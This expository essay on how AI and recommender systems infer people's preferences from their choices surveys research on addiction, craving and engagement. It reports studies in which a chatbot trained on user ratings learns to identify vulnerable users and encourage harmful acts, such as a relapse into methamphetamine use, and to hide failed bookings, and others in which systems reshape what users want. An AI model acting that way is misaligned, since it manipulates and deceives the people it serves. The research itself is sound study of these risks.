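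An economist using any of these methods would find no mistake in the choices of a contented user of Parfit's drug. This person injects every morning, calmly orders next month's supply in the afternoon, and has never wanted to be kept from the drug. Their choices are consistent and stay the same whether or not they feel the craving. The economist could object that the injections give them no pleasure, but would then be judging their choices by pleasure rather than preference.

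## What happens when a machine learns what people want from what they choose?

Social media feeds and AI assistants often infer preferences from choices, as economists do, and then act on the inference immediately. A system that mistakes a craving for a preference will supply more of whatever the person craves. It may also change what the person craves, which an economist studying old sales records cannot do.

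### From behavior to reward

Computer scientists call the general method inverse reinforcement learning. The system looks for a reward function that would explain what a person does. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. To find one, the system needs an assumption about how rewards affect people's choices. A common assumption is that people are "noisily rational", meaning they usually choose the better option but sometimes choose a worse one. In the standard version, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value.

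Suppose a woman takes a drug on nine of her ten free evenings and goes for a walk on the other. The system estimates that the drug is worth about 2.2 units more to her than the walk, because she chose it nine times as often and e to the power of 2.2 is about 9. Another woman spends nine free evenings with her daughter and one walking, and the system gives time with her daughter the same 2.2-unit advantage over walking. The first woman may hate her craving, while the second may think that nothing matters more than her daughter, but the system's estimates depend only on how often each woman chose each option.

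Because the assumption allows for slips, the system can still infer the right preference after a rare relapse. If the first woman took the drug on one evening in ten, it would conclude that she prefers walking. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that mistakes people keep repeating lead to wrong inferences. Someone with an addiction takes the drug repeatedly, so if taking it is a mistake, it is a mistake of this kind.

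Commercial feeds often use a simpler version of this inference. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post or linger on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). Some older systems also used people's ratings. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reports that companies have largely abandoned such ratings because they predict behavior less well. That is a good reason if the aim is to predict behavior, but it doesn't show that behavior is a better guide to what is good for people.

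### Why more data doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behavior alone can't reveal what a person wants. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions. If someone takes a drug whenever they can get it, two possible explanations are:

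- They want the drug, and they do what they want.
- They want to stay sober, and they do the opposite of what they want.

Both predict the same behavior. So does a third explanation, that the person has no preference either way and takes the drug automatically. Any set of wants is compatible with any behavior, given a suitable planner, because we can always choose a planner that ignores the person's wants and produces the behavior we observed.

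Watching the person for longer would not help, because the proof assumes that the machine already knows what they would do in every situation. That includes how much they would pay to have the drug locked away, so even this can't settle what they want. Guessing is also risky, because whatever the machine does, it can't rule out wants that would make its policy at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could have made.

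When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they argue that preferring the simplest doesn't help here. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds only a few symbols to the program, so an explanation based on a person's real wants is about as simple as one based on their exact opposites.

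A realistic account of someone's wants and biases, by contrast, is probably long, because it has to include many details. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program on which people want whatever they do can leave out all such details, so a machine designed to favor simple explanations will tend to select it. This last step is informal and depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language.

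People often recognize when a friend is acting against their own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong, and that a machine would need such assumptions too. Most of these assumptions are uncontroversial. For example, a beginner who loses at chess didn't necessarily want to lose. But researchers disagree about whether a cue triggers a mistake in someone with an addiction, changes what the person prefers, or sets off a habit. Behavior alone can't determine which view is right, so whoever programs the machine has to choose one.

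### Potato chips and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

Their model gives each user of an online platform a reflective self and an impulsive self. Each post or video is worth v on average to the reflective self, who could get W by doing something else instead. After each item there is a chance q that the reflective self is still interested. There is also a chance p that the item is so tempting that the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". On average:

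$$\text{benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{items viewed} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first part of each formula covers the time when the reflective self benefits from the visit. The second covers the time after that, when the impulsive self keeps scrolling and the user loses W on every item. If the total benefit would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and stays away from the platform.

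Here are some results when v = 2 and W = 1:

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting, not moreish | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting, fairly moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Interesting, very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Interesting, as moreish as users will accept | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer, not moreish | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

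A platform that measures only how much people view can't tell the last two rows apart, although one kind of content gives users nothing and the other gives them 10 units. If the platform can change only how moreish its content is, the content that keeps people longest brings them no benefit. Making it any more moreish causes them to quit, so as moreishness increases, use rises steadily and then collapses. This can happen even if the company cares only about its users' good, because it misinterprets their behavior.

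Moreish content isn't always bad for the user in this model. If making videos more gripping also makes them more worth watching, the user's benefit can rise along with viewing time up to a point. The model leaves out an important part of addiction, because watching one video in the model doesn't change how much the user will want the next.

Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones. On the simple desire theory, the impulsive self's desires would count too, and an extra hour of scrolling satisfies a long series of them. The zero in the table therefore depends on a view about which desires matter.

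### Systems that change what people want

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the possibility that the system changes its user's preferences. In their main example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this now, so the first time counts as −100. Once he has changed, he wants to see more, and each further time counts as +100. After three, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and it keeps rising. A system that tries to maximize Bob's total satisfaction over more than two steps, scoring each step by what he wants at that moment, will therefore convert him.

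This has the same structure as Parfit's offer. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize engagement over time already have much the same objective as the system in Bob's case. Such a system can change its users without anyone intending it, because changing them is one way to increase engagement.

A system that judged everything by Bob's initial preferences would prevent him from becoming a conspiracy theorist. But if it first learned his preferences when he was already a conspiracy theorist, it would act to keep him one. By the same reasoning, a system that first learned a woman's preferences while she was addicted would keep supplying the drug after she had changed her mind.

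Another suggestion is to make the system ignore the future, so that it gains nothing by changing people. Carroll and colleagues reply with the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes users trust the site less later. A system that looks only one step ahead will always choose clickbait, while one that looks further ahead may not. But looking further ahead also gives a system more time to benefit from changing people, so no single time horizon is safe.

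Franklin and colleagues propose considering people's preferences about how their preferences change. Someone may be happy to acquire a taste for opera by listening to it, but object to being tricked into it. The paper cites an account of autonomy on which inducing an addiction is unacceptable but learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are fine. This gives a clear reason not to convert Bob. It doesn't settle whether each conspiracy video benefits him after he has been converted, just as an objection to Parfit's first injection doesn't settle whether the later ones do any good.

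### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when developers train a chatbot on its users' ratings. They used a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which initially behaved well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down, trained the chatbot on these, and repeated the process.

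In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist. Its users badly wanted to do something harmful, and they gave high ratings to answers that encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was giving such answers. The researchers then made only some of the users vulnerable in this way, while the rest rewarded good advice. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged the harmful behavior, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

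One simulated user is a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days. He can barely stay awake at work, has some of the drug left in his car, and asks whether a small dose would get him through the week. His circumstances and question were the same in two versions of his description. When the description said that he depended too much on the chatbot and took its word as absolute truth, the chatbot told him to take the dose and be proud of himself. When the description said instead that he was willing to examine what his addiction was doing to his family, the chatbot congratulated him on the three days and suggested exercise or meditation.

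In a different setting, simulated users asked whether to try something risky for the first time, such as gambling. Those who tried it enjoyed themselves and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would go ahead. This is closer to Bob's case, because the user had no strong desire until the chatbot helped create one.

The researchers simulated the vulnerable users and admit that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit people who reward bad advice, but not how many such people there are. Two obvious safeguards also worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety training improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice. Having another model filter out harmful conversations did more, but in a ticket-booking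 task it led the chatbot to talk users out of booking instead of lying to hide failed bookings.

### Four weeks with a friendly AI

Williams and colleagues had no human users. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran two randomized trials with 3,534 people in Britain to measure wanting and liking separately. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, with jokes, displays of emotion and claims to have had experiences of its own. In the main trial, 2,028 adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

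After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. Attachment grew, though. Each week people said how sad they felt when their conversations ended, and this sadness increased in every group, slightly faster with the warmer versions. People who had talked to a warmer version were also about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. Yet they felt less and less understood over the weeks.

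The researchers also classified each person by whether their wanting and liking had risen or fallen:

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting fell or did not develop | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less look like a mild version of the pattern in addiction. But people's ratings fluctuate, so some would fall into this group by chance. The comparison between versions is better evidence, because the researchers assigned people to versions at random. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more person will show this pattern. Among people who also discuss personal and emotional topics, they estimate one more for every 11.

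Even this differs from "wanting" in Berridge's sense. The researchers measured wanting by sadness at parting, not by how driven people felt to get something. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, but the warmer versions as a group did not get significantly more goodbyes than the colder ones.

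The month of conversations with the warmer versions had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being. A desire theorist could object that these questionnaires mostly measure how people feel, when what matters is whether they got what they wanted. But then the theorist has to say that people who became more attached to an AI they liked less were gaining more from each conversation, which is the same uncomfortable conclusion as with sensitized craving.

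Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of single conversations. These results suggest that such ratings exaggerate how much people will like a warm chatbot after a month. A moderately warm version produced the most attachment of the five. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to that version's level of warmth.

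### Feeds built from what people say they want

If clicks are a poor guide, a platform could ask people what they want to see. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the top ten posts that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each of 806 users, along with the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the users about each post.

The algorithm chose posts that were angrier and more hostile to political opponents than the latest posts. Users liked its political choices 0.18 standard deviations less than the latest political posts, although Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Across all posts, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations. Engagement was therefore some guide to what people said they wanted, but it was least reliable on politics.

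The researchers then simulated a feed of the ten posts each user most wanted to see. It had less anger and hostility, but mainly because it had fewer posts from the user's political opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The simulation had only about twenty posts per person, and nobody used the feed.

Live tests have since given some support to asking people what they want. In a trial with 6,488 people, recommendations based on people's ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks than those based on their actual preferences, but people felt better off and were willing to pay more for the service. *Bonsai* (2025) describes a system that builds feeds from goals users write in their own words, and justifies this partly by citing research on compulsive and regretted use.

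In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people approved of 56% of posts in feeds based on an interview about what they wanted, compared with 50% in an ordinary feed, and disapproved of 22% instead of 28%. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports that the news feeds young adults put together for themselves resembled an engagement-maximizing feed less than random selections did. Unlike the simulated Twitter feeds, these feeds showed people about as much from the other side of politics as the engagement-maximizing feed did.

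These differences are mostly modest, and few of the people involved had anything like an addiction. The differences show that what people say they want can differ from what they click on, but a platform still needs a reason to favor what they say.

### What the remedies inherit

A machine that asks people what they want relies on endorsement, which has the same weaknesses here as elsewhere. People may give the answer they think respectable, as someone ashamed of a harmless glass of wine might. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) adds that people often can't explain their preferences, because they know what they prefer but not how they came to prefer it. It recommends combining what people say with what they do. Asking can also change the answer. In the 2026 interview study, people who had been interviewed rated every feed lower, including the ordinary one, perhaps because the interview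 made them think harder about what they wanted.

Stated preferences can also change over time. The restaurant owner might have asked the chatbot on Monday for help staying sober and on Thursday for permission to use. A system that follows stated preferences needs some rule for choosing between the two requests.

A second remedy is to model people's biases and correct for them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite systems that estimate a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too much weight to the present. These systems can work well when everyone agrees on what the bias is. But to treat a craving as a bias, the programmer, like the economist, needs a standard from outside the person's choices. The programmer must again choose whether that standard is pleasure or the plans the person makes when calm.

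The third is to idealize. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Carroll and colleagues classify this as giving one set of preferences a privileged status, and object that someone still has to decide which set. Franklin and colleagues explain that the idealizing conditions don't settle this, because some people would choose to judge their own wants with full information, calm and plenty of time to think, while others feel that their true preferences emerge in more emotional moments. If a fully informed version of someone would still crave the drug, the programmer must also decide whether the idealized version should keep that craving.

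Even a well-chosen set of preferences can lead a person away from well-being. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that serves his ambition will encourage him to become a poet and keep encouraging him after he wishes he weren't one.

### Wanting, liking or approval?

Writers on the forum LessWrong have discussed a version of this question for years. Scott Alexander's essay *Are Wireheads Happy?* (2010) uses the distinction between wanting and liking to suggest that people who stimulate their brain's reward system directly may badly want the next jolt without enjoying it. In a later essay, Alexander added approval as a third category, which a person gives to motives that fit their view of who they are. A machine that maximizes one of the three may serve the other two poorly.

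A machine designed to satisfy people's wants would supply Parfit's drug and make the craving for it as strong as possible. It would also miss pleasures that people rarely pursue. For example, someone may enjoy every apple they eat but hardly ever think of buying one.

Designing the machine to serve what people like avoids both problems but makes pleasure its only goal. Such a machine would have given Freud painkillers against his wishes. It might not have rejected the warm chatbots either, since people still found them slightly more engaging at the end of the month.

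Approval seems the best of the three for someone who hates their addiction. But Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak preference about one's preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. A machine can also change what people approve of, as well as what they want. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her about her diet. She ends up contentedly eating junk food and approving of the assistant's influence on her, though at the start she would have been horrified by this outcome.

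One could instead let the machine act only when the result is at least as good as leaving the person alone, judged by every set of preferences that person could have. Carroll and colleagues propose a rule like this and find that it is often too cautious. In Bob's case, it permits only inaction. The rule would prevent the machine from giving someone an unwanted craving, but it could also prevent it from helping an addicted person into treatment, because treatment would go against the preferences they have during a craving.
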